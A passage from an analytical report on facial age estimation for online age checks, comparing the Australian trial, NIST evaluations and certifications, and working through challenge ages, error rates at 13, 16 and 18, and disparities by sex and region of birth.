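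According to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025), the best systems had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.3 to 1.5 years. The trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) for Yoti shows that error varied with age. Across 2,123 images, the MAE was 1.41 years for 13-year-olds, fell to 0.95 for 17-year-olds, and rose to 1.93 at 20 and about 2.6 at 21 to 23, though the testers had only 98 images of people in that last group.

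Error is lowest at 17 partly because estimates tend towards the middle teens. Yoti's software judged 86 percent of 12-year-olds to be 13 or over and half of 19-year-olds to be under 18. An estimator that shifts its estimates towards 16 or 17 will look most accurate on people of those ages.

The trial's main finding was that age estimation "can be done in Australia". Its report describes expecting the software to enforce an exact age without a margin of error or a buffer (a challenge age above the limit) as a "fundamental misunderstanding". The trial measured whether software estimated ages correctly, not whether it protected children from unsuitable content, and no part of the face tests followed what children then saw online. The government nevertheless said the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians" from such content.

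Some of the trial's summaries are also less reliable than they appear. Its report says most systems reached a true positive rate of at least 92 percent at the 18 threshold "when estimated age ≥ 19". A true positive is an adult whom the software estimates to be 18 or over, so the rate among adults with estimates of 19 or over is 100 percent by definition. If the condition refers to people whose real age was at least 19, Yoti was well below 92 percent, passing about 69 percent of them. The figure makes more sense as the share of people estimated at 19 or over who were adults, but that is a different measure. The report also gives two totals for its image tests, 27,457 in the text and 28,514 in a graphic.

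The school results have a similar problem. The testers called Yoti's performance at the 18 threshold "consistently high" based on 26 pupils, four of whom were 17, although they state in the same report that fewer than 30 people of a given age is too few for statistical significance. The result at the 16 threshold is firmer, with an MAE of about 1.15 years across 247 pupils aged 13 to 17, in line with the laboratory figures.

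The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, complains that the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer, and that John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia was among the members who resigned in protest. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reported that an analysis by the Guardian disputed the claim that the software showed no significant bias. The trial's organiser, the Age Check Certification Scheme, also had ties to the industry it was judging, since Yoti lists it among the bodies that have approved its product.

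None of this makes the measurements wrong, and the detailed tables let anyone check them against the headlines. But the trial's findings rest partly on vendors' declarations, and it advises anyone considering Yoti's product to ask for newer evidence and "not rely on this test report". The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Persona* (2025) also cautions that being included "does not imply market readiness or regulatory acceptance". OpenAI and Character.AI therefore could not cite the trial as proof that their check is good enough.

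### What a certificate shows

Certification is narrower than either test, because a laboratory compares one product with a set of requirements and awards a pass or a level. Paravision, a face-analysis company that describes Persona as a partner, says in its *Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial Analysis* that the Age Check Certification Scheme gave it Level 3, "Highly Effective Compliance", with a precision score of 100 percent in an optional test for bias. A chatbot company would still need the software's error rates by age to work out how many 16-year-olds it would admit.

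The requirements are unsettled. By spring 2026 the international standard ISO/IEC 27566 had a published framework, but its parts on technical approaches and on analysis were still committee drafts, according to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, published a study requested by the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom. It considers the MAE, false positive rates and equality of errors between groups as possible measures of accuracy.

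Suppliers sometimes describe a test as if it were a certification. In its statement to the Australian trial, Yoti called its face estimator "Approved by NIST", but NIST does not approve estimators. Hanaoka and colleagues state that their NIST evaluation is not a certification programme and sets no minimum accuracy, because different uses need different levels.

### Do NIST's photographs make the software look worse?

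Yoti has reported an MAE of 1.3 years for its own software for ages 13 to 17. NIST's nearest figures, for ages 14 to 17, are higher. On the immigration office photographs, yoti-003 had an MAE of 1.6 years for boys and 3.1 for girls. On the border photographs, its MAE was 3.0 years for boys and 5.0 for girls.

Yoti's explanation is that NIST uses the wrong sort of picture. It says it trained its model mainly on selfies from phones and laptops, closely cropped to 720 by 800 pixels, because this size gives better accuracy. NIST's office photographs are 300 by 300 pixels, and its border photographs are smaller still.

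The Australian trial's laboratory results for 13- to 17-year-olds are slightly better than Yoti claims, with an average error of 1.2 years, weighted by the number of images. For ages 18 to 23 the average error is 1.5 years, while NIST measured between 2.4 and 4.3 years for yoti-003 at ages 18 to 24, depending on the photo set. The tests used different people as well as different photos, so image quality does not explain the whole gap.

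NIST's January 2026 results allowed a more direct test because they grouped mugshots by the number of pixels between the eyes. Yoti's newest algorithm, yoti-004, had an MAE of 1.71 years on white men aged 18 to 30 whose eyes were 120 to 199 pixels apart. Robin Tombs, Yoti's chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that these mugshots were the NIST images most similar to phone selfies and that the result supported the company's internal tests.

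The figure supports Yoti, but it cannot show how much the extra pixels helped. The previous version, yoti-003, had an MAE of 2.3 years on mugshots of men aged 18 to 30. The newer figure comes from different software and from a sample limited to one race and to sharper pictures, and any of these differences could have lowered the error. Measuring the effect of resolution alone would require testing the same algorithm on the same people at different resolutions.

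Idemia's and Innovatrics's software performed well on the border photographs on which Yoti's made large errors, which suggests that image quality only partly explains those errors. A supplier whose software does badly on poor pictures may have trained its model too narrowly.

The camera is also unlikely to explain the gap between boys and girls. Immigration officers photographed both in the same offices with the same equipment, yet Yoti's error was nearly twice as large for girls. The Australian trial reported Yoti's results by age and skin tone but not by sex, so it doesn't show whether selfies close that gap. Yoti's figure of 1.3 years seems believable as an average error for teenagers taking good selfies, but it is much less reliable for a 16-year-old girl in a dark bedroom.

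### Live users and attacks

The opposite criticism is that NIST's test is too easy, because it uses stored photographs of people who were not trying to fool anyone. Hanaoka and colleagues leave out live sessions, as well as disguises, cosmetics and other attacks. They describe their work as a test of age estimation, not of a complete age check.

Leaving out live sessions could bias the results in either direction. A live product can reject a blurred picture, ask the user to move closer or refuse a frame with two faces in it, which should reduce error. Yoti says that its product checks image quality and confirms that there is only one face. But a 16-year-old may get several tries and, unlike a visa applicant, has a reason to look older.

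Laboratories test defences against fake faces separately. In January 2026, *Yoti PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2026) reported that the testing company iBeta had made 450 attempts to pass off a fake as a live person on an iPhone 16 Pro running Yoti's software. iBeta used three kinds of fake 150 times each, and every attempt failed. The usual statistical rule therefore puts the true success rate below about 0.7 percent (three divided by 450), but only for fakes like the ones iBeta made. The letter leaves to a fuller report how often the software turned away real people.

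A liveness test also doesn't measure age. A 15-year-old with a drawn-on moustache is a live person and should pass, so the age estimator still has to be accurate despite the moustache. NIST doesn't include such attacks when it tests age estimators, and iBeta's attack tests don't cover age estimation. The Australian trial came closer to testing both together, with scenarios for photographs held up to the camera, deepfakes, masks and hats. Yoti's product passed every scenario, but the trial recorded each result as a single "Pass" and did not give the number of attempts.

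## Errors near age limits and the use of a higher challenge age

A check that passes anyone estimated to be 18 or older makes no allowance for error in the estimate. This doesn't matter for most people. An error of three years would not change the result for a nine-year-old or a 45-year-old, but an error of a few months can change it for someone aged 17 or 18.

Suppose an estimator's errors average 2.2 years in size and follow a bell curve centred on zero. A person aged 17 and a half then has a 43 percent chance of being estimated at 18 or over, and a person aged 18 and a half has the same chance of being estimated under 18. A more accurate estimator would narrow the range of ages where the result is this uncertain, but someone who turned 18 yesterday would still have about an even chance of being estimated under 18.

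Error rates measured across all ages can understate errors near the limit. Athar and colleagues applied the exact rule to SwinAge, their estimator for India's identity system. It classified 5.67 percent of under-18s as adults and 2.35 percent of adults as under 18. Both groups include many people far from the limit, such as toddlers and pensioners. If the under-18s were spread evenly by age and every mistake fell on those aged 14 to 17, about a quarter of those teenagers would have been classified as adults. Athar and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates would be higher in a narrow window around the limit.

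### What a higher challenge age changes

The usual remedy for errors near an age limit is a challenge age, as in the "Challenge 25" rule for alcohol sales. With an age limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25, a 17-year-old passes only if the software overestimates their age by more than seven years.

A higher challenge age burdens young adults who are already over the age limit. Hanaoka and colleagues report, for each algorithm, the share of each age group estimated to be 25 or over in NIST's immigration office photographs. Regula's algorithm, one of the best, passed 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds, 4.0 percent of 18-year-olds, 7.6 percent of 19-year-olds and 12.0 percent of 20-year-olds. It therefore sent 96 percent of 18-year-olds to the fallback check, although all of them were entitled to enter. The margin sends nearly all 17- and 18-year-olds to that check, where an identity document usually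 settles the matter, but it does not make the software any better at telling the two ages apart. People of about 25 now have a roughly even chance of being sent to the check, but this affects them less because they are more likely to have a document.

Lowering the challenge age T lets more young adults through immediately but also lets in more minors. Changing T cannot reduce both errors because it doesn't change the age estimates. Reducing both requires better software or better photographs.

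Sources disagree about the usual size of the margin. Hanaoka and colleagues call seven years conventional for a limit of 18. Educated Guesswork's blog post *Understanding age assurance accuracy* puts the margin at two to five years in practice. It also cites figures that Yoti supplied for a challenge age of 20, which show that more than a third of 18-year-olds failed, compared with 0.12 percent of 30-year-olds. The failure rate just above 18 may be much higher than a third, because Yoti's software judged half of 19-year-olds in the Australian trial to be under 18, and all of those would also have failed at 20.

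Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), from the UK's online safety regulator, found that some services did not use a challenge age, although Ofcom's guidance treats it as an important step.

### How many minors pass, year by year

For eight of NIST's 33 algorithms, the table shows the percentage of people of each age whom the algorithm would have admitted, based on the office photographs in the August 2025 results. The second column gives the MAE in years for ages 18 to 24 on the same photographs.

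| Algorithm | MAE | Age 14, T = 25 | Age 15, T = 25 | Age 16, T = 25 | Age 17, T = 25 | Age 17, T = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| regula-000 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| cognitec-000 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| incode-000 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| innovatrics-001 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| yoti-003 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
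| viante-000 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 9.5 |
| hzailu-001 | 5.9 | 24.6 | 33.6 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 26.3 |

Under Challenge 25, the share of 17-year-olds admitted ranges from 1.9 percent with Idemia's newer algorithm to 52.2 percent with the one from Hangzhuo AIlu, a Chinese company. Eight of the 33 algorithms admitted fewer than 5 percent of 17-year-olds, and 15 admitted more than 10 percent. The protection Challenge 25 provides therefore depends on the algorithm. A service using it with one of the weakest algorithms would admit 14-year-olds at a higher rate than a service using Regula's software would admit 17-year-olds.

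The rates at which minors pass rise steeply with age, so any single figure for "under-18s" depends on the ages of the minors tested. Regula's rate is 24 times as high at 17 as at 14. A supplier that tested mainly on 13- and 14-year-olds could truthfully report that hardly any minors passed. Hanaoka and colleagues advise testing a working system on the mix of ages and sexes expected among its users.

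NIST's headline rate for Challenge 25 avoids this problem because it appears to be the share of 17-year-olds an algorithm admits. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* reported that the rates for the first six algorithms, in May 2024, ranged from 4.7 percent (Incode) to 35.3 percent (Neurotechnology) on the office photographs. These figures are the same as the two companies' rates for 17-year-olds. By August 2025 the best rate was 1.9 percent. In the update of 15 May 2026 it was 1.7 percent, plus or minus 1.0, for an algorithm from Dermalog, according to Biometric Update. If this is the same measure, the improvement since August 2025 is well within the uncertainty. Dermalog's progress is clearer, since its two earlier entries admitted 13.4 and 15.2 percent of 17-year-olds.

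A service can also choose T by first deciding what share of minors it is willing to admit. On the office photographs, Regula's algorithm needs a challenge age of 22 to keep the share of 17-year-olds admitted under 10 percent, 23 to keep it under 5 percent and 26 to keep it under 1 percent. Yoti's newest algorithm in those results needs 24, 26 and 30. Hangzhuo AIlu's needs 31, 32 and 36, which would send almost every young adult to the second check. These thresholds seem to come from pooling everyone in the photographs, whereas the rates in the table are averages of 12 groups, so the figures do not match exactly.

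On poorer pictures, such as the border photographs, most algorithms would need a higher challenge age to hold minors to the same rates.

### Why the average error does not give the pass rate

Suppliers usually advertise the MAE, and it is tempting to work out from it how many minors would pass. For errors that follow a bell curve and average zero, the standard deviation, σ, is

σ = MAE × √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 × MAE.

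If Regula's errors followed a bell curve, its MAE of 2.2 years would imply a standard deviation of about 2.8 years. A person aged 17 and a half would need an overestimate of at least 7.5 years, or 2.7 standard deviations, to reach 25. About 0.3 percent of people that age would therefore pass. The measured rate for 17-year-olds was 2.4 percent, about seven times as high.

One reason is that large errors are more common than the bell curve predicts. If Regula's errors followed the curve, half would be smaller than about 1.9 years. Half were actually smaller than 1.7 years, so most errors were smaller than the curve implies and a minority were much larger. Combining the MAE with the spread of the absolute errors, which NIST also publishes, gives a wider σ of about 3.0. But a bell curve of that width would still pass only about 0.7 percent, because it has a shorter tail than the real distribution.

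If the software overestimated everyone's age by one year, the first calculation would give 0.9 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Regula's estimates for the visa photographs were 1.18 years too high on average, but that figure covers all ages, and Regula's bias for 17-year-olds in the office photographs may be different.

The remaining differences come from who was photographed. The 2.4 percent is an average of the rates for 12 groups, divided by sex and region of birth, which ranged from zero to at least 7 percent. A group with a high rate can raise the average well above the rate for a typical 17-year-old. The MAE of 2.2 years is for people aged 18 to 24, in whatever proportions they appeared in the photographs. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, Regula's MAE was 1.5 years for boys and 2.4 for girls.

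The table shows that the MAE does not reliably rank products for this purpose. Innovatrics's algorithm has an MAE of 2.3 years and Incode's 3.0, yet they admitted nearly the same share of 17-year-olds. Idemia's has an MAE of 2.6 years and admitted fewer than half as many as either. Hanaoka and colleagues advise against using the MAE to judge a threshold decision, because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. A modest average error can consist largely of underestimates, which inconvenience adults but do not admit minors, or largely of overestimates, which can admit minors.

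Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reported that the ranking of algorithms by pass rate in NIST's newer results also changes with the threshold and with the weight given to each age.

### Ineffectiveness and inconvenience

To compare algorithms on a single scale, Hanaoka and colleagues combine the rates for different ages into two measures. Ineffectiveness is a weighted average of the false positive rates of everyone under the limit:

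ineffectiveness(T) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FPRᵢ(T) / Σ wᵢ pᵢ

In this formula, *i* runs over the ages below L, wᵢ is the share of the population aged *i*, pᵢ is the probability that a person of that age would try to get in, and FPRᵢ(T) is the share of people that age whom the software estimates to be T or older. The formula for inconvenience has the same form, but *i* runs over the ages from L upwards, false negative rates replace false positive rates, and pᵢ is the probability that a person of that age would use the service.

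The table shows the results for Regula's algorithm on the office photographs, with an age limit of 18. The last column shows the inconvenience that error-free software would cause at the same challenge age.

| Challenge age | Ineffectiveness | Inconvenience | Inconvenience with perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.021 | 0.069 | 0.074 |
| 25 | 0.003 | 0.126 | 0.130 |
| 28 | 0.001 | 0.190 | 0.185 |
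| 31 | 0.001 | 0.255 | 0.241 |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 cuts ineffectiveness to a seventh and nearly doubles inconvenience. Raising it beyond 28 barely reduces ineffectiveness any further, while each additional three years sends another 6 or 7 percent of adults to the second check.

The ineffectiveness figures are probably too low. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that older minors should count for more because they are more likely to try, and they assume that 60 percent of 17-year-olds and 1.1 percent of 13-year-olds would do so. But their printed formula has the exponent the wrong way round, so it gives the youngest the greatest weight, and the published values fit that formula. If each age from 14 to 17 has the same number of people, weights that fall with age reproduce the published 0.003 for Regula at T = 25, and also the values for Viante and Hangzhuo AIlu. Weights that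 rise with age, as their explanation requires, would give Regula about 0.019 at T = 25, roughly six times the published figure, and about 0.004 at T = 28. Hanaoka and colleagues call their model ad hoc and expect analysts to replace it with local data. Those analysts should start from the rates for each age, not from the published totals.

The inconvenience figures are limited in a different way, because they mostly reflect the policy and not the quality of the software. They give equal weight to all 54 ages from 18 to 71, and perfect software with T = 25 would divert people at seven of those ages, 18 to 24, which is 13 percent of them. Regula's result is almost exactly the same. Viante's algorithm has a much lower figure at T = 25, 0.036, but only because it overestimates people's ages, and it admitted 37.3 percent of 17-year-olds.

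Equal weights also understate the burden for any service with a young audience. Regula's 0.126 means that about one adult in eight goes to the second check. If a service's adult users were all between 18 and 20, in equal numbers, 92 percent of them would. Educated Guesswork cites traffic estimates in which people aged 18 to 24 make up 15.5 percent of Facebook's visitors and 31 percent of Pornhub's. Even perfect software with T = 25 would send all of them to a second check, so the same rule would inconvenience about twice as large a share of Pornhub's visitors as of Facebook's.

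Hanaoka and colleagues count adults aged between the age limit L and the challenge age T in their measure, since the challenge age exists only because the software is imperfect. They rejected the objection that these adults could be discounted because they should perhaps expect a second check, as they do when they buy alcohol. Counting them seems right for a comparison with other kinds of check, since an identity document check would not turn away a 22-year-old because of their age.

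### Reporting errors at the threshold in use

Athar and colleagues also argue for reporting error rates at the threshold where a system will make decisions. In their results for SwinAge, the overall MAE of 2.94 years does not show how much the error rate varies between thresholds. They tested the software at three ages that matter in the Indian system: five, when children start to give fingerprints and iris scans; 18; and 60, when some pensions begin. With no margin, it wrongly estimated that 21.4 percent of people aged 60 or over were under 60, but that only 2.35 percent of adults were under 18.

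Athar and colleagues also tested SwinAge's optional margin on both sides of the age limit, with a document check for anyone whose estimated age falls within it. A margin of 1.8 years reduced the share of under-18s classified as adults from 5.67 to 2.15 percent, and the share of adults classified as minors from 2.35 to 0.78 percent. A margin of 2.9 years reduced these shares to 1 percent and 0.38 percent. They chose the 2.9-year margin using the test results themselves, so it might perform slightly worse on new photographs.

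Both error rates fall here, although moving a threshold should lower one only by raising the other. This happens because Athar and colleagues leave out the people whom the software sends to a document check. NIST counts every adult among them as a false negative. A margin of 2.9 years would send a large share of 18- to 20-year-olds to a document check, and none of them would be counted in the 0.38 percent. A buyer comparing two suppliers' false negative rates has to find out whether they include adults referred in this way.

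A margin on both sides of the age limit would suit a chatbot with a teenage version. With a challenge age alone, a 12-year-old who looks 12 is asked to show a document, just as a 22-year-old might be. With a lower margin as well, the service could place anyone who looks under, say, 15 in the teenage version at once and ask for documents only in doubtful cases. But the few adults who look that young would stay in the teenage version unless the service also offered an appeal.

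### Limits at 13 and 16

Many age limits are lower than 18. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, and the UK government announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-16s from certain social media. A seven-year margin would keep younger children out at these limits as well as it does at 18. Hanaoka and colleagues give a rough rule that the false positive rate depends on the gap between a person's age and the challenge age. By this rule, 15-year-olds should pass a challenge age of 23 about as often as 17-year-olds pass one of 25. They warn that the rule is only approximate. Regula's false positive rate was 2.4 percent for 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 and 3.1 percent for 20-year-olds at 28.

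A high challenge age can make the face check of little use, because most of the teenagers whom the service is supposed to admit fail it and need another check. With a limit of 16 and a challenge age of 23, Regula's algorithm would pass fewer than 5 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds and fewer than 10 percent of 18-year-olds. Even at a challenge age of 21, which lets in just under 5 percent of 15-year-olds, it would pass fewer than 10 percent of 16-year-olds. With a limit of 13, a seven-year margin would set the challenge age at 20, and fewer than 10 percent of 15-year-olds would pass.

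A smaller margin between the age limit and the challenge age requires more accurate software, and the selfies in the Australian trial gave lower errors than NIST's photographs. According to Paravision, the trial tested age gates at 13, 16 and 18. Persona entered a product built on Paravision's age estimator, and Paravision reports that the product's average error across all gates and settings was 1.56 years, compared with 1.66 for the next best.

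A rough estimate, assuming Persona's errors follow a bell curve, is that a check with a challenge age of 16 would pass about 22 percent of people aged 14 and a half and fail about 40 percent of people aged 16 and a half. Yoti's software had a smaller error in the trial's schools, about 1.15 years, which gives 15 percent and 36 percent. With Persona's error, raising the challenge age to 18 would reduce the share of people aged 14 and a half who pass to about 4 percent, but 78 percent of people aged 16 and a half would then fail.

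These estimates are probably optimistic, since the same method gave far too low a figure for 17-year-olds at T = 25. The method should do better here because the thresholds are closer to people's real ages, where the result depends less on rare large errors. It still leaves out bias, which matters more when a one-year shift covers half the distance between the two groups. Yoti's estimates in the trial were skewed towards the middle teens, which would raise the estimated ages of many 13- and 14-year-olds towards 16.

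Ofcom's July 2026 report covers only checks for whether someone is over 18, not checks for minimum ages of 13 or 16. Ofcom promised to give Parliament a rapid assessment of what works at 16 by the end of October 2026.

Educated Guesswork argues that a service cannot use facial age estimation to apply one threshold at 16 and another at 18, because the method cannot reliably distinguish ages less than two years apart. The bell curve with Persona's error supports this. On that curve, only about 38 percent of people aged 17 and a half would be estimated to be 16 or 17, while 22 percent would be estimated to be younger and 40 percent older. A band from 13 to 17, like the one for ChatGPT's teenage version, is easier to apply because it is five years wide. About 80 percent of people aged 15 and a half would be placed in it correctly. Half of the rest would be judged too young for the service, and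 half old enough for the adult version.

The second check is also weaker at these ages. A 22-year-old who fails at T = 25 can usually show a driving licence or a passport. Educated Guesswork points out that many children have no identity document, so a 16-year-old who looks 15 may have no way to prove the software wrong.

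## Error rates by sex, region of birth and skin tone

An age estimator can treat a group of people unfairly by tending to overestimate or underestimate their ages. Overestimation admits more of the group's minors to the adult version of a service. Underestimation sends more of the group's adults to a second check, and those who cannot pass it may lose access. A company that looks for bias in its complaints will find only underestimation, because adults who fail the estimate notice and can complain, while minors who pass have no reason to.

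The MAE ignores whether an error is an overestimate or an underestimate. Suppose the software overestimates the ages of one group by two years on average and underestimates those of another by two years, and that the errors in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. Both groups then have the same MAE. With a challenge age of 25, however, about 5.8 percent of people aged 17 and a half would pass in the first group and 0.3 percent in the second. Among 27-year-olds, 13 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second would go to the second check.

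NIST's results include real cases in which girls and boys have different error rates despite similar MAEs for the two sexes. On the immigration office photographs, Hanaoka and colleagues measured an MAE for Ondato's first algorithm of 3.1 years for women aged 18 to 30 and 3.0 for men. Yet the algorithm estimated 7.3 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or over, against 2.7 percent of boys. Part of the reason is that its MAE differed by sex at those younger ages, so a buyer who saw only the adult figures would have missed the problem. Even MAEs for the right age group can be insufficient. Idemia's newer algorithm had an MAE for ages 14 to 17 of 1.9 years for girls and 1.7 for boys, but it admitted 0.9 percent of the girls and 0.2 percent of the boys.

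### Seventeen-year-olds in twelve groups

NIST divides the people in its office photographs by sex and six regions of birth. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds in each group whom four algorithms estimated to be 25 or over in the August 2025 results, with NIST's margins of error.

| 17-year-olds | regula-000 | yoti-003 | dermalog-002 | neurotechnology-000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, East Africa | 7 ± 2 | 11 ± 3 | 11 ± 3 | 39 ± 5 |
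| Girls, West Africa | 9 ± 3 | 14 ± 4 | 14 ± 3 | 64 ± 5 |
| Girls, East Asia | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 12 ± 2 | 29 ± 2 | 24 ± 2 |
| Girls, South East Asia | 2 ± 1 | 14 ± 3 | 30 ± 5 | 21 ± 4 |
| Girls, South Asia | 3 ± 1 | 12 ± 2 | 26 ± 3 | 13 ± 2 |
| Girls, East Europe | 2 ± 1 | 5 ± 2 | 31 ± 5 | 12 ± 3 |
| Boys, East Africa | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 0.9 | 7 ± 3 | 76 ± 4 |
| Boys, West Africa | 3 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 | 5 ± 2 | 84 ± 4 |
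| Boys, East Asia | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 36 ± 2 |
| Boys, South East Asia | 1.1 ± 0.8 | 3 ± 2 | 8 ± 3 | 28 ± 4 |
| Boys, South Asia | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 9 ± 2 | 20 ± 2 |
| Boys, East Europe | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 6 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 |
| Average of the 12 groups | 2.4 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 35.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Regula's algorithm, one of the best overall, passes 17-year-old girls born in East Africa about five times as often as those born in East Asia. Yoti's error rates vary more by sex than by region, and girls born in East Africa pass about nine times as often as boys born there. Dermalog's second entry has its highest error rates for girls born outside Africa, and Neurotechnology's first entry classified at least three quarters of the African boys as adults of 25.

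West African girls had the highest error rate for 25 of the 33 algorithms, and NIST lists East European boys as having the lowest for 25. Across all regions, 30 of the 33 algorithms admitted a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17. The exceptions were Daon's entry and both of Neurotechnology's.

NIST calculates the margins by drawing photographs at random from a group, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate. It repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that covers 95 percent of the results. The groups are not large, with 316 photographs of West African boys aged 17 and 1,563 of East Asian boys. In a group of about 316, a rate of 0.3 percent corresponds to one photograph. The gap between East African and East Asian girls under Regula's algorithm is well outside the margins, while the gap between East and West African girls is within them.

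The error rate of zero for East European boys is less certain than its margin of zero suggests. Resampling a group with no errors always gives a margin of zero, whatever the group's size. By the usual statistical rule for zero events, 316 photographs without an error would still be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 1 percent.

### What the Gini coefficient measures

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally a population shares its income. Hanaoka and colleagues apply it to error rates. For *M* groups with rates x₁ to x_M and an average rate μ, it is

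G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2M(M − 1)μ),

where both sums run over all the groups. The formula takes the difference between every pair of groups, averages these differences and divides by twice the average rate. It gives 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if a single group has all the errors. With only two groups it reduces to their difference divided by their sum, so rates of 2 and 6 percent give 0.5.

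The formula divides by the average rate, so it measures only relative inequality and can make a bad product look fair. The lowest coefficient at age 17, 0.13, belongs to Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm, which admitted between 34 and 68 percent of the 17-year-olds in every group. Regula's coefficient is 0.59, although its worst group has a far lower error rate than Hangzhuo AIlu's best. The coefficient also tends to fall when error rates rise. For Cognitec's algorithm, it drops from 0.66 at age 16 to 0.55 at 17 and 0.45 at 18 because more people in every group look 25 as they get older.

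Ratios and differences can also move in opposite directions when the photographs get worse. On the office photographs, Yoti's latest algorithm in those results admitted 0.8 percent of boys and 5.6 percent of girls aged 14 to 17, a ratio of seven. On the lower-quality border photographs, it admitted 7.7 percent of boys and 19.7 percent of girls. The ratio fell to about 2.6, while the gap widened from about 5 percentage points to 12.

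The group with the higher error rate can change with the type of photograph. Youverse's algorithm admitted 5.1 percent of girls and 2.6 percent of boys on the office photographs, but 14.3 percent of girls and 24.8 percent of boys on the border photographs. A supplier's fairness test on good photographs therefore can't show how its product treats people who take selfies in poor light.

### The burden on adults

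Young adults tend to pass most easily in the same groups where minors do. Regula's algorithm immediately admitted 14 percent of 18-year-old women born in West Africa and 0.2 percent of 18-year-old men born in East Europe. Nearly all 18-year-olds go to the second check anyway, so the difference matters more for people in their mid to late twenties.

Among adults, the bias by sex seems to favour women. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that the first entry from Entrust-owned Onfido had a false negative rate of 6.0 percent for women and 12.8 percent for men, the lowest and second-lowest that NIST had recorded. A group with larger random errors would normally have more false negatives among people well over 25, so the lower rate for women suggests that the software overestimates their ages.

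How a group's error compares with other groups' can change with age. Hanaoka and colleagues list the groups with the highest and lowest average signed error at each year of age. With Cognitec's algorithm, West African girls had the highest error in their teens, meaning the software overestimated their ages most, but West African women had the lowest by their early forties. This has little effect at a challenge age of 25, because the software will estimate almost no 42-year-old to be under 25, but it would affect a service that used the same software to check eligibility for a pension or a seniors' discount.

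Athar and colleagues found a similar pattern by sex in India. SwinAge's MAE was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, and the gap was largest between the ages of 15 and 20. Athar and colleagues suggest that cosmetics and styling may be part of the reason.

### Why region of birth and not skin tone

Many tests of face software group people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. Hanaoka and colleagues refuse to use it, for three reasons. Dermatologists designed the scale to describe how easily skin burns in the sun, and it does not measure pigmentation accurately. A dermatologist is supposed to assign the type by examining the patient, but skin colour in a photograph depends on the lighting, camera settings and screen. The researchers' main objection is that skin tone is only one of many features a neural network can use. Cheekbones, eyelids, lips, jaws and freckles may also affect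 an age estimate, and the scale does not record them.

They also had race labels for the mugshots but rejected them as unreliable. The records for the office photographs included country of birth, and they used 34 countries where that is a reasonable guide to ethnicity. They left out countries such as the United Kingdom, France and the United States, where many people have ancestors from other continents.

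Grouping people by region of birth is defensible but has drawbacks. Each region covers very different people. Nigeria alone has Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller groups. The six regions also leave out most of the world's chatbot markets, since they include nobody born in the Americas, Western Europe, the Middle East, southern Africa or the Pacific. A Black teenager born in Chicago and a Moroccan teenager born in Marseille both fall outside the analysis, and the error rate for West Africa is only a guess at the rate for either.

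NIST's figures are also hard to compare with those of the Australian trial, which broke down Yoti's laboratory results by skin tone but not by sex. In NIST's test, Yoti's largest differences were between boys and girls. Its rates at age 17 ranged from about 3 percent for East Europe to 9 percent for West Africa when the sexes were averaged together, but from 0.6 to 14 percent when they were separated. A table by skin tone alone could therefore look fairly even while girls in nearly every row passed several times as often as boys.

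### People the tests leave out

NIST's six regions do not cover Indigenous Australians, Māori or Indigenous people in the Americas, so NIST reports no error rates for these groups.

NIST cannot report on disability either, because its records hold a person's age and in some cases sex and country of birth, but nothing about health. Estimates may be less accurate for people with facial paralysis, burns, a cleft lip or a genetic condition that changes the shape of the face, because few of the faces used to train an estimator will resemble theirs. The software will still return an age for them, and a large error could recur each time the same person tries, as happened across Noah Kalina's self-portraits.

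The evidence on transgender people is almost as thin, because SwinAge's test set included only 26, too few to calculate an error rate. NIST reports results for only two sexes, and this omission is more serious because those results differ. If the software gives older estimates for female faces, nobody can predict from these tables how it will estimate the age of a trans girl or a trans boy, with or without hormone treatment.

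The same gap exists for the products that chatbot companies use. Persona is missing from NIST's August 2025 results, and OpenAI gave no error rates for its age predictor at launch, so neither source shows how error rates vary between groups. If the predictor misjudges a group's ages from their writing or hours of use, and the face check misjudges the same group's ages from their faces, the two errors will combine in a way that neither company's separate figures would show.

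### Are the gaps narrowing?

Individual developers have removed very large disparities, which is the best evidence of improvement. Neurotechnology's first entry, from October 2023, admitted 84 percent of West African boys aged 17 and 76 percent of East African ones. Its second, nine months later, admitted 10 and 12 percent respectively. The rate for East Asian boys barely changed, from 36 to 37 percent. The high African rates evidently came from a fault in one product, not from an inherent difficulty in estimating age from African faces.

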